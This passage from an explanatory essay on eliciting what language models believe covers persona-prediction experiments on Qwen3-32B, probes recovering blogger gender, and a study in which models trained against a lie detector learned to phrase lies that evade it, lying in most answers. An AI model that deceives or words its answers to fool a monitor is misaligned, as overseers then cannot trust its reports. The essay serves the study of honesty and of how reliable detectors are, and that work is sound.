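Chat assistants add another possible source of error. Training teaches a language model to write as a character with a name and a personality. The model might predict what this character would say, including its mistakes, or it might use everything it knows to pursue the character's aims. If it is predicting the character, an answer could be the character's sincere opinion and still differ from what is most likely according to the model's world model.

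*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested these possibilities in 2026 on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The researchers trained it on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 believes a falsehood, such as that lipoic acid isn't a cofactor for a certain enzyme. They then asked the model eight questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the fact itself. The prompts told the model it was Qwen3, told it that it was Claude, told it to role-play Qwen3, or gave it no identity.

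Under every prompt, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief. It was more likely to assert the falsehood itself when told it was Qwen3, and most likely when told to role-play. We would expect this if the model partly predicts what its character would say.

The effect was moderate for harmless errors and much smaller for dangerous ones, such as the belief that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only at high temperatures. It disappeared when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them. Exceptions included a harmless error about haemoglobin, for which the effect was small, and the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which the trained model repeated just as often when told that it was Claude.

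In another test, the model was taught facts from 2025 and told that Qwen3's knowledge ended in October 2024. A model that predicts what its character would say should decline to answer questions about these facts, claiming not to know them. It did this 5% of the time when told it was Qwen3, 17% when role-playing, and 2% when told it was Claude. Before it learned the facts, the rates were between 36% and 56%, so whether it declined depended much more on its own knowledge than on its character's.

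The researchers concluded that the model shows some sign of prediction but is mostly just the character. They consider this a negative result because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They acknowledge that the model might treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act as the documents describe. The dangerous errors may also have been less believable.

Both experiments used the same basic technique to implant facts. Documents that treated a falsehood as true changed the model's assertions in many contexts, while documents that attributed the falsehood to Qwen3 mainly taught the model about Qwen3. This agrees with the experiment on historical figures, where playing a character mostly changed a model's answers rather than its representation of the facts. Asking the model the same question under several identities is therefore an easy check, since an answer that changes with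 the name probably reflects the character rather than the model's belief.

An answer that doesn't change could still be wrong. Each document about Qwen3 stated the truth, so the model had been given both the mistake and the correction. But the hospital's training data has no document stating that the atypical pattern marks a disease and that radiologists wrongly believe it is harmless, so every character that the network plays might share the mistake.

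### Failures that nobody planted

In July 2026 researchers proposed studying elicitation failures that occur without anyone planting knowledge in the model. Language models can often infer a writer's gender from a blog post, but may reply that they have no access to personal information. Researchers can check the answers against the bloggers' own records, without relying on expert judgment. The knowledge also comes from ordinary training, so this case is closer to the hospital's problem than one where a fact is implanted with thousands of documents.

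When the researchers made Qwen 2.5, another 32-billion-parameter model, commit to an answer, it gave the wrong gender for 29% of 400 posts, sometimes after reasoning that supported the right one. They then collected 34 wrong answers with persuasive arguments. A linear probe on the model's activations from before it began to reason gave the right gender in 74% of these cases.

That result shows that the activations contained useful information, but not that the model believed the right answer. The probe had learned from correct labels, so it might have combined clues that the model never combined. A better test for ELK would be whether a method can recover the answers without such labels, as internal coherence maximisation did on a similar task. Natural failures of this kind still concern facts that people understand, and a single personal trait provides limited evidence about other subjects.

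The researchers also trained models on the false answers to see whether they would become dishonest in general. Training on false answers usually had nearly the same effect on unrelated tests as training on true ones, and even training on answers chosen to contradict the probe had only weak effects elsewhere. A gap between what a model represents and what it outputs therefore doesn't by itself show a general tendency to deceive.

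### Training against a lie detector

A good test of belief could also be used in training, by penalising a model whenever its answer differs from what its activations suggest it believes. But the model might learn to pass the test without answering honestly. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when this happens.

Their dataset has 65,000 conversations, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts the facts. For example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the lie denies a recorded incident in which an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the data to detect lies, then simulated human raters who like lies unless the probe exposes them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a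 detected lie −1. The chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is:

P(a preferred to b) = e^(points for a) / (e^(points for a) + e^(points for b))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie does so about 12% of the time. The best strategy is to tell lies that the probe misses, so the reward itself doesn't favour honesty.

The researchers compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that a reward model scores highly, so the model can explore ways of evading the probe. Three of the trained models illustrate the results:

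| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Trained model's answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying increased abruptly as the detector got worse. Models lied in over 85% of answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, and nearly all those lies evaded the detector used in training. With DPO, lying increased gradually. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a sensitive detector leaves too few undetected lies in the data for the reward model to learn what they have in common. A reward model with access to the true scores generally led to more lying, which supports this explanation.

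*Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's shorter account, reports that lying also fell when the model was penalized more strongly for moving away from an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening this penalty reduced lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When the penalty was very weak, the model wrote almost every lie from one template, which began with a note that it was responding with caution.

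Based on these results, the recommendations are to use a detector that catches over 90% of lies, avoid methods that explore freely, keep a strong penalty, and hold back another monitor that plays no part in training. It is uncertain whether they would work for much larger models. The experiments used one dataset and Llama models with at most 8 billion parameters that were already fairly honest. A more capable reward model might also learn to recognise undetected lies from fewer examples.

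The detector always read the original model's activations on the finished text, not those of the model being trained. The trained models therefore learned to word lies so that the detector classified them as honest. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to disguise its own activations if the detector read those instead.

Biased experts would also mislabel some of the detector's training data. Cundy and Gleave could label lies correctly because each one contradicted a stated fact. If radiologists supplied the labels, a detector might classify "there is a tumour" as a lie on scans where they had missed one. Training the network against that detector could then remove a correct answer while making the network appear more honest.

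*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that about 25 researchers discussed how studies should evaluate such detectors. They agreed almost unanimously that researchers must explain in each study how they know whether a model is lying. Most did not want every study to test what happens when developers train against the detector, because they considered this a major research question of its own. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a detector with good published results is safe to use in training.

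### Checks that developers can use now

**Withheld ground truth.** The hospital can set aside some patients with reliable diagnoses for a final test. It must not use them to train the network, fit a probe or choose between methods, since any of these could tune the result to the test.

The withheld patients must include enough cases that experts get wrong. If radiologists misread 5% of scans, 100 randomly chosen patients will include about five such cases. If they misread 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that the 100 patients include none, and the hospital would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

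The diagnoses could also share the experts' error if pathologists learned the same mistaken rule or doctors ordered biopsies only for suspicious scans. The test would then favor answers that imitate the experts.

Although Herrmann and Levinstein exclude future events from tests of accuracy because nobody yet knows the answers, developers can record a model's forecast now and score it once the event has happened. The model also cannot have memorised the answer.

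The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting its honest probability. If a network's world model gives a patient a 70% chance of falling ill, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.25 for reporting 90%. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive money for a good score and might not care about it, but developers can use the score as a training loss.

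An accurate forecast doesn't guarantee an honest answer about its cause. The imitating network in the first example predicts that the patient will get worse and still answers "no tumour". The hospital therefore has to check whether the network's answers about tumours agree with later events that tumours cause. Expert opinion can affect both these events and how they are recorded. If doctors who overlooked a tumour record the death as heart failure, the records will appear to confirm the original reading. Treatment also changes outcomes, so a tumour that radiologists found may do less harm than one they missed.

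**Agreement between unrelated methods.** Methods whose errors are independent will rarely all be wrong about the same scan. Agreement means much less when the methods share a source of error, like the raters who learned from one textbook. Seemingly different methods, such as a probe, an oracle and a persona, may learn from the same expert labels or read the same representation of expert opinion.

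The hospital should therefore choose methods that depend on different evidence. It could compare a probe trained on expert labels with one trained on laboratory measurements, and intervene on the model's representations to see which one affects the forecasts. When the methods disagree about a patient, it can arrange further tests. But the methods won't disagree if they all make the same error, so the hospital still needs to test some patients at random.
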